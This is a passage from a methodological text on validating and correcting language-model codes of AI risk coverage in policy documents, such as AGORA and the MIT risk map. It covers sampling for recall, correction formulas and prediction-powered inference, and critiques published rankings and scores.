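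To see how far luck could have affected that estimate, researchers can use the Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion. Here $\hat{p}$ is the estimated recall, $n$ is the number of true cases and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If the model finds eight of the ten relevant documents, the interval for recall runs from about 49% to 94%, so the model might be missing half of the relevant documents or almost none. The $n$ in the formula is ten, not 200, because the 190 documents that don't address the risk don't affect recall.

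| True cases in the sample | Found by the model | 95% interval for recall | Random documents needed at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% | 200 |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% | 400 |
| 60 | 48 | 68% to 88% | 1,200 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 2,000 |

Researchers would need 60 true cases, and therefore 1,200 documents, to estimate recall to within about ten percentage points. The federal collection has only 684. Reading all of them would remove the uncertainty from sampling, but if two coders each read every document at half an hour per document, they would need 684 hours in total.

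Even with 190 documents available for measuring specificity, the estimate can be too imprecise when few documents address the risk. Suppose the model wrongly flags four of the 190. Its specificity is then about 98%, with an interval from 95% to 99%. In a collection of 1,000 documents, 950 of which don't address the risk, the model would produce between about eight and 50 false alarms, compared with 50 true cases. A sample of 200 therefore can't rule out that half of the documents in a published count are mistakes.

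### Reading more of the likely cases

Researchers can get more true cases from the same amount of reading by choosing more of the documents that probably address the risk. Suppose the model assigns a code to 60 documents out of 1,000. People read all 60, and a random 140 of the remaining 940:

| Group | In the collection | People read | Truly address the risk | Weight | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
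| Model assigned the code | 60 | 60 | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| Model did not assign it | 940 | 140 | 2 | 6.71 | 13.4 |

The sample now contains 47 true cases instead of about ten, but it no longer resembles the collection. To correct for this, researchers give each document a weight equal to the size of its group divided by the number of documents that people read from it:

$$w_h = \frac{N_h}{n_h}$$

Each of the 140 documents represents 940/140, or 6.71, documents. The two missed cases therefore represent about 13.4, and recall is 45 out of 58.4, or 77%. Without the weights, recall would be 45 out of 47, or 96%, and the estimated prevalence would be 23.5% instead of 5.8%.

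This design measures precision very well because people have read every document the model flagged. It is much less useful for measuring recall, because the estimate of missed cases rests on two documents out of 140. The plausible range for recall still runs from about 49% to 92%, which is hardly better than with a simple random sample.

Reading time is better spent on documents the model is likely to have missed. For example, researchers could use a broad word list, or tell a second model to flag even doubtful cases, to pick out 80 suspicious documents from the 940. If people read all 80 and find 12 true cases, they can count those 12 directly, without extrapolating.

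They still have to sample the other 860, because both methods may have missed the same documents. If a random 100 of them contain no true cases, up to about 3% of the 860, or 26 documents, could still be true cases. Recall would then be somewhere between 54% and 79%. That range is still wide, but checking only 40 more documents has made it much narrower.

Coders should see all the documents in random order, with nothing to show which group each came from. Researchers also need to record the weights when they draw the sample, because they will need them if they use the sample to correct the published counts.

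### When experts disagree

All these calculations treat the human codes as correct. If the human coders miss two of ten true cases and the model finds all ten, the model will appear to have raised two false alarms, and its precision will be measured as 80% instead of 100%. The manifesto experiment had a similar difficulty with its official coding. More training for the coders can reduce this problem, but qualified people will still disagree on some questions.

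For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) asked six people with legal training to judge whether fictional AI systems complied with the EU's AI Act. All six listed regulation as a specialization and attended a training session on the Act. The researchers used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for the systems, which included software for credit scoring and exam proctoring. Three of the six people scored each excerpt's probability of compliance with a particular article from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

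Krippendorff's alpha for the human readers was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two people, a strict reader who scored well below the rest and a lenient one who scored well above. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. The team kept their scores because it didn't want to exclude people after seeing the results. That was the right decision for an answer key, since nothing shows that either reader was wrong about the law.

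The widest disagreement concerned a credit scoring system and the Act's article on risk management. One person gave a score of 1 and the other two gave 5. Marino and colleagues compared the models' scores with the median human score, which here was 5. A model that answered 1 would be four points off, the largest possible error, although a person with legal training gave the same answer.

Of the ten models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed most closely with the experts' median score. Its weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones, was 0.863, and the model's scores were within one point of the median on all but seven excerpts. The kappa is higher than the experts' alpha, but this doesn't show that the model judges compliance better than they do. The two statistics are different, and taking the median of three scores cancels out some of the strictness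 and leniency that lowered the experts' agreement with each other.

OpenAI's o3 mini ranked the excerpts much as the experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but it scored them 0.74 points too high on average. Its scores were above the median for 54.2% of excerpts and below it for only 1.7%.

Judging compliance is harder than deciding whether a law mentions carbon emissions, so coders of AI risks should be able to do better than 0.651 on many codes. For the harder codes, researchers can compare how well the model agrees with people to how well people agree with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, made this comparison using a second annotator who saw neither the first annotator's labels nor the model's. On the code with the lowest human agreement, kappa was 0.54 between the two people and 0.52 between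 the model and a person. The study reasonably concludes that much of the difficulty comes from the distinction itself.

Replacing the model with another person would therefore not have helped much. But a model and a person with similar kappas can still make different kinds of mistakes. Two people may disagree in both directions, so their errors roughly cancel out in a total count, while a model may make nearly all its errors in the same direction. Researchers should check whether the model assigns the code more often than each person does, as well as how often they agree.

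### Comparing the map with AGORA's hand codes

A validation study tests whether the model applied one project's codebook as careful readers would. A tougher test is whether another team, using its own codebook, found the same subjects in the same documents. Adcock and Collier call this convergent validation, and the MIT map is unusually well suited to it because people have already coded AGORA's documents by hand.

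The two codebooks don't match exactly. AGORA has one code for governing bias in AI outputs, while the MIT taxonomy covers much of the same subject with two, unfair discrimination and unequal performance across groups. A fair comparison would count a document as positive in the MIT map if it has either code. The codes for economic sectors may be easier to pair. The MIT map's 14 sectors follow a standard classification of North American industries, and Arnold and colleagues describe AGORA's application codes as comparable in detail to that classification's broad categories.

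Invented results for bias in 600 documents could look like this:

| | AGORA: bias | AGORA: no bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT map: mentioned (2 or 3) | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| MIT map: not mentioned (1) | 20 | 440 | 460 |
| Total | 100 | 500 | 600 |

The model and AGORA's annotators agree on 87% of the documents. The annotators consider only operative text, whereas a brief mention in a bill's findings is enough for a 2 from the model. The model could therefore be right about many of the 60 documents that have no bias code in AGORA.

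The other 20 documents are harder to excuse. Annotators found an operative provision about bias in each, and a document with such a provision must normally mention bias, so either the annotators were wrong or the model missed it. Someone could check by reading all 20 in a few days. If the annotators were right about all 100 of their documents, the model's recall for documents with operative text on bias would be 80%.

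The top score allows the opposite check. A score of 3 requires governance measures with clear procedures, which AGORA's annotators should nearly always have treated as operative text. If a document has a 3 for discrimination but no bias code in AGORA, the 3 is therefore likely a false alarm. Looking for such documents would directly check for the model's tendency to assign coverage when a text contains governance-related language.

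AGORA's codes are not fully reliable, because its own pairs of coders agreed on only 15 of 21 documents for the code with the lowest agreement. Low agreement between the model and AGORA on such a code could therefore come from errors in either set of codes. The comparison also requires the model and AGORA's coders to have read the same version of each document. The model must not have been given AGORA's codes or summaries, since part of the agreement would then come from copying.

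Nobody appears to have published this comparison, although the data are public. AGORA's codes are available as a bulk dataset, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's document view shows the map's ratings for each document. The Initiative's validation study may eventually include the comparison, and CSET researchers have worked with the team from the start. An outside researcher could begin now with bias and two or three sectors. Reading the 80 disagreements in the table would be much less work than coding 600 documents, but the researcher should also read a random sample of the 520 on which AGORA and the map agree, because the annotators and the model may have made the same mistake.

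## Correcting the counts for coding error

Researchers can correct the published shares once they have measured how often a coder misses a risk or finds one that isn't there. This is worth doing even when the coder is accurate, because a coder can classify more documents correctly than another and still report a less accurate share. Suppose ten of 100 documents address a risk. A coder that misses five of them and wrongly codes five others classifies 90 documents correctly and reports the correct share, 10%. A coder that misses none and wrongly codes six classifies 94 correctly but reports 16%.

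The reported share of documents in a category is correct only when the number of missed cases equals the number of false alarms. Grimmer, King and Superti (2015), in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, give an example in which 70% of documents belong to a category. A coder who is right about 80% of the documents inside the category and 80% of those outside it reports 62%, missing 14 of every 100 documents and wrongly adding six. At 90% accuracy, the coder reports 66%. For rare risks, the reported share is usually too high, because false alarms outnumber missed cases.

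### The correction formula

Let $p$ be the true share of documents that address the risk and $q$ the share that receive the code. The coder finds true cases at a rate equal to its sensitivity ($Se$) and wrongly codes the other documents at a rate of one minus its specificity ($Sp$):

$$q = p \times Se + (1 - p)(1 - Sp)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

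$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

In the two examples below, the observed shares match those for governance failure and multi-agent risks in Hung and colleagues' federal documents, but the error rates are assumptions.

| | Common code | Rare code |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 39% | 1.3% |
| Assumed sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Assumed specificity | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Calculation | 0.09 / 0.6 | 0.003 / 0.79 |
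| Corrected share | 15% | 0.4% |

In a collection of 684 documents, the correction would lower the common code's count from 267 to about 103 and the rare code's from nine to about three. The rare code would lose a larger share of its count (about 70%, compared with 62%), even though its specificity is much higher.

### When the formula breaks down

If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the formula divides by zero. A coder with these values assigns the code at the same rate to documents that address the risk and documents that don't, so its codes contain no information about the share. If the sum is a little above 1, the formula magnifies errors in its inputs.

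The correction can also give an impossible result. With a specificity of 0.98 instead of 0.99, the corrected share of the rare code would be −0.9%. The corrected share is negative when the coder assigned the code less often than the assumed false-alarm rate alone would predict. Researchers can report zero, but they should also suspect that the specificity was wrong for this collection. Similarly, an observed share higher than the sensitivity gives a corrected share above 100%.

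Error rates can differ from one set of documents to another. A model tested on short bills may produce false positives more often in long defense acts. Correcting the counts for those acts with the specificity measured on the bills would then remove too few false positives.

Even with the right documents, the error rates are estimates. When people have coded $n_1$ true cases and $n_0$ other documents, and the coder has coded the whole collection, the standard error of the corrected share is roughly:

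$$SE(p) \approx \frac{1}{Se + Sp - 1}\sqrt{\frac{p^2\,Se(1 - Se)}{n_1} + \frac{(1 - p)^2\,Sp(1 - Sp)}{n_0}}$$

For the common code, with 100 documents of each kind, this comes to about 6.5 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 15%, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 28%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, so coding more true cases would hardly reduce it.

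The approximation works badly for shares near zero. For rare codes, researchers can instead draw thousands of plausible pairs of sensitivity and specificity, calculate the corrected share for each pair, set negative results to zero and report the middle 95%. A rough version of this calculation shows how uncertain the corrected share is when the sample is small. One false alarm among 100 irrelevant documents is compatible with a specificity from 94.6% to 99.8%. If the sensitivity is 0.8, the corrected share is then between zero and 1.4%, a range that includes the uncorrected 1.3%. With ten false alarms among 1,000 irrelevant documents, the upper limit falls to 1.0%.

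Sometimes researchers have no trustworthy answer key, only two coders who disagree. Grimmer and colleagues show what can be learned from the disagreement. In their example, the true share is 70%, the two coders report 64% on average, and they agree on 70% of documents:

| What the researcher assumes | Possible true share |
|---|---|
| Each coder is right at least 65% of the time in each category | 45% to 98% |
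| Each coder is also equally accurate in both categories | 64% to 97% |
| The coders are also as accurate as their agreement allows | About 70% to 76% |

The last range is narrow enough to be useful, but it is valid only if the coders are right whenever they agree. That is a poor assumption when the coders are two language models, because both may misunderstand "governance failure" in the same way.

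### Estimating shares without classifying documents

In 2010 the political scientists Daniel Hopkins and Gary King proposed a method that estimates the share of documents in each category without classifying individual documents. They pointed out that a classifier can be right about most documents and still give badly biased estimates of these shares, which are often all a social scientist wants to know.

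The simplest version uses one word. Suppose "emissions" appears in 60% of the hand-coded documents that address environmental harm and in 5% of the others. In the rest of the collection, it appears in 10.5% of documents. If documents of each kind use the word as often there as in the hand-coded set, then the share $p$ of those remaining documents that address environmental harm satisfies $0.105 = 0.6p + 0.05(1 - p)$, so $p$ is 10%. This is the same correction formula, with the presence of the word replacing the coder's label.

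Hopkins and King used many words and could handle any number of categories. Their program takes a small random set of words and records which combination of them, $s$, each document contains. It then looks for the category shares $p_k$ that best explain how common each combination is:

$$P(s) = \sum_k P(s \mid k)\,p_k$$

The program repeats this with other sets of words and averages the results. The hand-coded documents don't need to have the same category shares as the rest, so researchers could hand-code old documents and estimate shares among new ones. Hopkins and King tried the method on several kinds of text, including blog posts about the US presidency, and reported roughly unbiased estimates even where the best classifier did poorly.

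The method assumes that documents in a category use the same words in the same proportions in both sets of documents. In 2023 King, with Connor Jerzak and Anton Strezhnev, acknowledged that it can perform worse when language changes between the two sets or when different categories use similar words. Their revised version performed substantially better across 73 datasets.

Dallas Card and Noah Smith raised a more basic objection in 2018. Annotators choose a code based on the text, so it's more reasonable to expect the same text to get the same code than the same code to come with the same words. For example, if Congress began to address environmental harm through grants instead of reporting duties, the typical words would change even though the coding rules stayed the same.

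Researchers who have the whole of an archive such as AGORA also have a practical reason to use a method other than Hopkins and King's. They can draw a random sample from the archive to hand-code, so they don't need the assumption about words. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, note that research on estimating shares has usually dealt with collections that differ from the hand-coded set. When the two don't differ, the hand-coded average is already "an extremely strong baseline".

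### Using a random sample to correct the average

Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning both use a sample coded by humans as well as the model. They measure the average difference between the model's codes and the human codes in that sample, then correct the model's average for the whole collection by that amount.

Suppose a model has coded a collection of 10,000 documents for one risk:

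1. People code a random 200 of the documents and find the risk in 34 of them, or 17%.
2. In the same 200 documents, the model found the risk in 81, or 40.5%. It is therefore 23.5 percentage points too high.
3. In the other 9,800 documents, the model found the risk in 39%.
4. Subtracting 23.5 points from 39% gives a corrected share of 15.5%.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a general version of the formula:

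$$\hat{p} = \lambda\,\bar{m}_{\text{rest}} + \left(\bar{h}_{\text{sample}} - \lambda\,\bar{m}_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the human share, $\bar{m}$ is the model's share, and $\lambda$ determines how much weight the model's codes get. In the steps above, $\lambda$ is 1. The estimate is right on average for any fixed $\lambda$, however biased the model is, but its precision can vary a lot. If the model found 31 of the 34 true cases and wrongly coded 50 other documents in the sample, the results would be:

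| Weight on the model's codes | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None ($\lambda$ = 0) | 17% | 5.2 points |
| Full ($\lambda$ = 1) | 15.5% | 6.4 points |
| About the best weight ($\lambda$ = 0.36) | 16.5% | 4.6 points |

Giving this model's codes full weight produces a worse estimate than ignoring them, and even the best weight barely improves on the human sample alone. If the model had wrongly coded three documents instead of 50, the margin of error with full weight would be about 2.5 points. People would have to code about 850 documents to get the same margin without a model.

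Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) proved in *Prediction-Powered Inference* that confidence intervals of this kind are valid without assumptions about the model. Their framework also covers quantiles and regression coefficients.

Design-based supervised learning lets some documents have a higher chance of hand coding than others. It also uses information such as a document's year or type:

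1. Researchers choose a probability, $\pi_i$, of hand-coding each document and draw the sample accordingly. Every document needs some chance of selection.
2. They train a statistical model on the hand-coded documents to predict the human code from the language model's code and the other information. The prediction for each document, $\hat{g}_i$, comes from a version trained without that document.
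3. They give each document an adjusted code.
4. They average the adjusted codes, or use them in a regression in place of the human codes.

The adjusted code is:

$$\tilde{y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\left(y_i - \hat{g}_i\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is the human code, and $R_i$ is 1 if people coded the document and 0 if they didn't. Suppose a document has a prediction of 0.3 and a one in ten chance of being coded by hand. If nobody codes it by hand, its adjusted code is 0.3. If people code it and find the risk, the adjusted code is 0.3 + 10 × 0.7 = 7.3, and if they don't find it, the adjusted code is 0.3 − 10 × 0.3 = −2.7. These values can't be interpreted for a single document, but their average is right because each hand-coded document also represents nine similar ones that nobody coded by hand.

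In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, a model with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true regression coefficient only 40% of the time. The correction restored proper coverage and also performed well on 18 real datasets. But it needs a sample from the collection that researchers want to describe, so a sample from AGORA's March 2026 snapshot can't correct the codes of documents its staff added in June.

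These methods also assume that the hand codes are correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the correction to samples in which two people code each document and an expert rules on only some of them. The extended method uses the expert's rulings to correct the human codes, then uses the corrected codes to correct the model's. In experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the documents on which the expert had ruled. The expert also has to review some documents on which the coders agree, since otherwise nobody would notice mistakes that both coders made.

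### Errors that differ between groups

Coding errors do the most damage to comparisons. Suppose 10% of documents in each of two jurisdictions address a risk, and a model finds 86% of those documents in both. Its specificity is 98% in jurisdiction A but 90% in B, perhaps because B's laws are longer or the model read them in translation.

| | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 10% | 10% | None |
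| Share the model reports | 10.4% | 17.6% | 7.2 points |
| Corrected with the average specificity (94%) | 5.5% | 14.5% | 9 points |
| Corrected with each jurisdiction's own specificity | 10% | 10% | None |

The model makes B look much more concerned about the risk than A. Correcting both shares with the same error rates makes this false difference larger, because the formula subtracts the same amount from each share and then divides by 0.8. Removing the difference requires separate error rates for A and B, each estimated from a random sample from that jurisdiction. Two samples of 200 may not be enough. If human coders found the risk in 10% of each sample, the margin of error for the difference, based on their codes alone, would be about six percentage points.

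Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found this problem in 1.25 million news comments that people had already rated for toxicity. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without "you" or a related word, but 51% of those with four or more such words. Replies deep in a thread address other commenters more often, so toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies in Haiku's codes, while it fell slightly in the human ratings. Correcting with Haiku's overall error rates more than doubled the false rise, to 2.02 points per level.

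In a sample of the comments, rewriting "you" in the third person removed about two thirds of the distortion, which is good evidence that the word caused much of it. Choosing the model that agreed best with the human raters would not have helped. When Yue and Vance made seven models flag as many comments as the raters did, the two with the highest agreement distorted the trend most.

The same thing could happen across years. Suppose 10% of AI laws address a risk in each of seven years, and a model finds 80% of them every year. If it wrongly codes 5% of the other laws as addressing the risk in the first year, and one percentage point more each year, the reported share rises from 12.5% to 17.9%. Lawmakers would seem to be paying more attention to the risk, but the increase would come only from laws containing more language that the model miscodes.

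Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, use a simulation to show why overall accuracy can't reveal such problems. The simulated coders searched medical records for side effects of a drug with a true effect of 1.0. A coder with 85% accuracy and random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. A coder with 93.6% accuracy that mostly missed side effects among treated patients produced 0.37, and one with 93.8% accuracy that mostly missed them among untreated patients produced 1.43.

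Corrections based on random samples can handle such errors, but small samples may not be enough. Yue and Vance tested such corrections in simulations, using intervals that should contain the true result 95% of the time. In the worst combinations of model, dataset and statistic, the intervals did so in only 79% of trials with design-based supervised learning and 55% with a version of prediction-powered inference. Some of these combinations involved statistics that depended heavily on a few comments, which a small random sample is likely to miss.

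### How often another model changes the conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much a researcher's choice of model and prompt affects the conclusions. The name refers to "p-hacking", or trying different analyses until one looks statistically significant, but "LLM hacking" can also be accidental. They had 18 models repeat 37 coding tasks from 21 published datasets, with several reasonable prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those drawn from human coding.

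The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest 50%. These figures are averages of two error rates. GPT-4o, which did best, found a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human codes showed none, and missed or reversed 36% of the differences that the human codes showed. Random codes would have averaged about 53% on the same measure.

A researcher who wanted a particular result could often get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed its direction. Limiting the choice to the seven best models still allowed a false difference in about 70% of cases.

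Prediction-based correction methods greatly reduced false differences, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model codes without a correction. With 1,000 hand-coded texts, Baumann and colleagues got the best results on average by using only the hand codes. This is plausible for mediocre models, as the example with 50 false alarms shows, but a more accurate model's codes should be worth using.

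The 31% is not an estimate of how many published studies are wrong. A result can count as wrong because it moves from just below the conventional significance threshold to just above it, even if the estimated difference hardly changes. The team also generated about half of the hypotheses by splitting texts on keywords, and the models are now old. Current models probably have a lower figure, although Yue and Vance's results show that they can still create false trends.

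Nobody seems to have published a direct reply in 2026, but *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* disputes the assumption that human codes are correct. Three political scientists and 13 models coded texts from 14 published studies. All but the oldest model agreed with the political scientists about as well as they agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most about texts on which the political scientists also disagreed. Ambiguous texts could therefore explain some of the "wrong" conclusions, but not all of them, because when more than one person had coded a text, Baumann and colleagues removed it if the annotators disagreed.

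*Observational Equivalence* also proposes a way to report a share as a range that allows for ambiguous texts, without having people read every document. The method uses disagreement among several models to make an initial estimate of which documents are ambiguous, and people check a random sample to correct that estimate.

Other 2026 papers also suggest that the choice of model can change the results. Yang and Wang had eight models rescore the essays from an experiment on teaching literacy. The estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 in the original study. When Yang and Wang used models to recode Russian state television news, the codes from some models reproduced the original finding that officials got credit for good economic news, while the codes from others suggested that officials got blamed for bad news.

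Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they left out the uncertainty from choices such as which model and prompt to use. In a test that used models to rate the safety of chatbot answers, the choice of rating model accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Coding more documents doesn't reduce this uncertainty. Using three models and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by about half, at nine times the cost.

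### What to print beside each percentage

A table of risk coverage should let readers see how much of each percentage could be coding error. For the invented collection of 10,000 documents, the entry for one risk could contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What counts as addressing the risk | Any mention |
| Share the model reported | 39% |
| Corrected share, with its 95% interval | 16.5% (12% to 21%) |
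| Errors in the hand-coded sample | Missed 3 of 34 true cases; wrongly coded 50 of 166 others |
| Uncorrected shares from other models and prompts | 24% to 43% across nine combinations chosen in advance |
| Documents that people found ambiguous | 4% of the sample |

The error counts are more useful than a single accuracy figure because readers can see that the sensitivity was estimated from only 34 documents and can repeat the correction with other assumptions. If the table compares countries, years or types of document, it needs a corrected share and error counts for each group.

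Researchers who have no hand-coded sample can at least report the specificity at which false positives could account for the whole count. That specificity is one minus the observed share. If a model finds a risk in 5.6% of documents, a specificity of 94.4% would produce that count even if no document addressed the risk. For a share of 1.3%, the figure is 98.7%.

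## Judging published maps of AI risk coverage

Three published measurements of AI policy give raw counts or scores, but no corrected shares or error rate for each risk. Readers can still learn a lot from the researchers' methods, and sometimes from simple arithmetic.

| | Federal study | Forum matrix | Account of enacted laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Hung and colleagues | *Most AI governance doesn't govern* | Emerging Technology Observatory |
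| Purpose | Find sectors where federal attention and expert concern diverge | See how well prominent policies cover major risks | Describe how Congress has approached AI |
| Documents | 684 federal documents, proposed and enacted | 21 laws, frameworks, declarations and company policies | 147 enacted laws or parts of laws |
| Categories | 24 risks and 14 sectors | 29 risks in eight groups | AGORA's codes |
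| Coder | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One person | AGORA's annotators |

### Federal documents and vulnerable sectors

Hung and colleagues measured breadth as the share of the 684 documents that mention a risk or sector, and depth as the share of those mentions that reach the top score. Only four risks have a breadth above 30%, and none has a depth above 50%, so most documents that mention a risk give it a few sentences at most.

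The differences between sectors are just as large:

| Sector | Documents that mention it | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 (60.7%) | 68.0% |
| Public administration | 392 (57.3%) | 68.6% |
| Scientific services | 392 (57.3%) | 41.1% |
| Information | 310 (45.3%) | 44.8% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 (24.9%) | 39.4% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 (13.6%) | 38.7% |
| Accommodation, food and other services | 33 (4.8%) | 6.1% |

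Some of these differences probably come from how people draft federal documents. Any reference to a sector counts as a mention, and most federal documents assign work to an agency, so a coder could find public administration in almost all of them. But a bill that applies to every company selling AI covers banks without mentioning finance. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found a similar pattern across all of AGORA and concluded that AI documents have prioritized institutional, technical and security-oriented contexts. That may be true, but the counts would look much the same if drafters simply named agencies more often than industries.

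The vulnerability ratings come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi survey of 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. The specialists rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). They gave their ratings anonymously in three rounds, and before the second and third they saw the others' ratings and reasons and could revise their own.

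Vulnerability combined exposure (how much people and operations depend on AI) with sensitivity (how badly the harm would affect them). Neither measures how much existing law protects a sector. The experts rated only risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. They came from many countries and rated sectors in general, while the documents are all American.

The experts gave finance a median rating of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30% of the documents on any of the seven broad risk domains mention it. Public administration had a median rating above 4 for only three risks, but more than half of the documents in every domain mention it.

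### Subtracting a share from a rating

Hung and colleagues turn this comparison into a score for each sector. For each risk $i$ and sector $j$, they convert the median rating $v_{i,j}$ to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtract $s_{i,j}$, the share of documents mentioning the risk that also mention the sector. They call the result the attention divergence:

$$AD_{i,j} = \frac{v_{i,j} - 1}{4} - s_{i,j}$$

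Experts rated finance 5 for fraud, which becomes 1 on the new scale. Of the documents coded as covering fraud, 20% mention finance, so the divergence is 0.8 (unless that count really belongs to weapons). The sector's overall score is the root mean square of its 24 divergences:

$$AD_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{24}\sum_{i=1}^{24} AD_{i,j}^2}$$

Squaring gives large divergences more weight. With only two risks, a sector with divergences of 0.4 and 0.4 would score 0.40, and one with 0.8 and 0 would score 0.57.

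Subtracting a share of documents from a vulnerability rating may not make sense. The formula treats a rating of 5 as equivalent to a share of 100%, so finance would have no divergence on fraud only if every document about fraud mentioned finance. Hung and colleagues agree that the two quantities have no common unit and that nobody should expect a share of 100%. They respond that the scores only rank sectors and don't measure the size of any gap.

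This answer is only partly successful, because the ranking can also depend on the choice of scale. Here are two invented sectors, each with a single risk:

| | Rating | Share of documents | Divergence | Divergence if a 75% share counts as full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector A | 5 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Sector B | 3 | 15% | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Sector A has the larger divergence under the published formula, but sector B does if 75% is the most any sector could realistically reach. The data don't determine which scale is right.

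If one sector has a higher vulnerability rating than another and a smaller share of documents mention it, its divergence will be larger on any reasonable scale. Finance appears to meet this condition when compared with health care, since the experts placed it among the three most vulnerable sectors overall and far fewer documents mention it. The finding that finance has the largest divergence therefore doesn't depend much on the formula, but the order of the sectors in the middle easily could.

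Squaring also removes the minus signs. If a sector has a rating of 3 and 80% of the documents on a risk mention it, its divergence is −0.3, which means it gets more attention than its rating suggests. Once squared, this adds as much to the score as a divergence of +0.3. A high score can therefore come from too little attention, too much, or a mixture of the two. This matters most for public administration, which has moderate ratings and heavy coverage.

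The score also includes AI welfare, which none of the documents mention, so the share is zero divided by zero. Hung and colleagues in effect set it to zero, so the whole rating counts as a divergence. Saeri and colleagues had left these ratings out of their sector figure because the survey had no way to represent AI systems as potentially vulnerable. When Hung and colleagues removed AI welfare from the attention score, only two neighbouring sectors swapped places and finance stayed first.

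A second version of the score, the integrated governance divergence, adds depth. Here $d_{i,j}$ is the share of documents mentioning both the risk and the sector that provide good coverage:

$$IGD_{i,j} = \frac{v_{i,j} - 1}{4} - \sqrt{s_{i,j}\,(0.1 + 0.9\,d_{i,j})}$$

The 0.1 is a floor that gives brief mentions some credit. Because of the square root, including depth can oddly lower the divergence for sectors that documents rarely mention. If the rating is 5, the share is 20% and the depth is 40%, the square root is about 0.30 and the divergence is 0.70, compared with 0.80 from mentions alone. Yet only 8% of the documents on the risk cover the sector well. If the share is 70% instead, including depth raises the divergence from 0.30 to 0.43. This may partly explain why the gaps for information and national security widened once Hung and colleagues included depth.

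They also tested a floor of 0.05, which made health care and national security swap places. Both robustness checks change the formula but not the model's codes, so neither tests how coding errors would affect the ranking.

### The Forum matrix

Covi Franklin, who wrote *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, published the matrix in April 2026. It has 609 scores, one for each of 29 risks in 21 documents, and their average is 0.64 out of 3. The averages for the eight groups of risks are:

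| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 |
| Governance and institutional | 0.85 |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 |
| Long-term and existential | 0.67 |
| Information and epistemic | 0.62 |
| Operational and infrastructure | 0.48 |
| Human and societal | 0.35 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 |

A score of 1 means that a document acknowledges a risk without doing anything about it, so even the highest average is barely above the score for a mention. Franklin concludes that acknowledgement without action is the dominant mode of AI governance. The average alone can't show this, because a few detailed documents among many zeros would produce the same average. Franklin also reports the distribution of scores by group, which is more informative: 58% are 0, 30% are 1, 10% are 2 and 2% are 3.

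Some of these figures contradict each other. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company plans to manage dangers from more capable models, averages 2.3 for alignment and control. But Franklin writes that no company policy scored a 3 on any individual risk, and an ordinary average can't exceed 2 if none of the scores do. Franklin also calls 2.3 the highest score anywhere in the matrix, yet 2% of the group scores are supposedly 3.

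Some company policies may have received a 3 without the enforcement that the rubric requires, or Franklin may have calculated the averages differently. Franklin published the scores with excerpts and reasons, so a reader could check. Until someone does, it's safer to conclude that enforcement is rare in these 21 documents than to rely on the 2% figure.

Comparisons between companies and governments need similar care. The EU AI Act scores 1.3 for alignment and control and 0.5 for security and conflict, while the policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind score 2.3 for both. Franklin writes that voluntary commitments outperform the most comprehensive binding regulation on these risks. The commitments may well be more specific, but a recommended practice earns a 2 on this scale, so a company can score well with a policy it is free to change.

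Franklin acknowledges that the scale can't distinguish a well-drafted provision from a poorly drafted one. Only one person did the scoring, so nobody knows how often a second person would have given the same scores.

### What Congress has enacted

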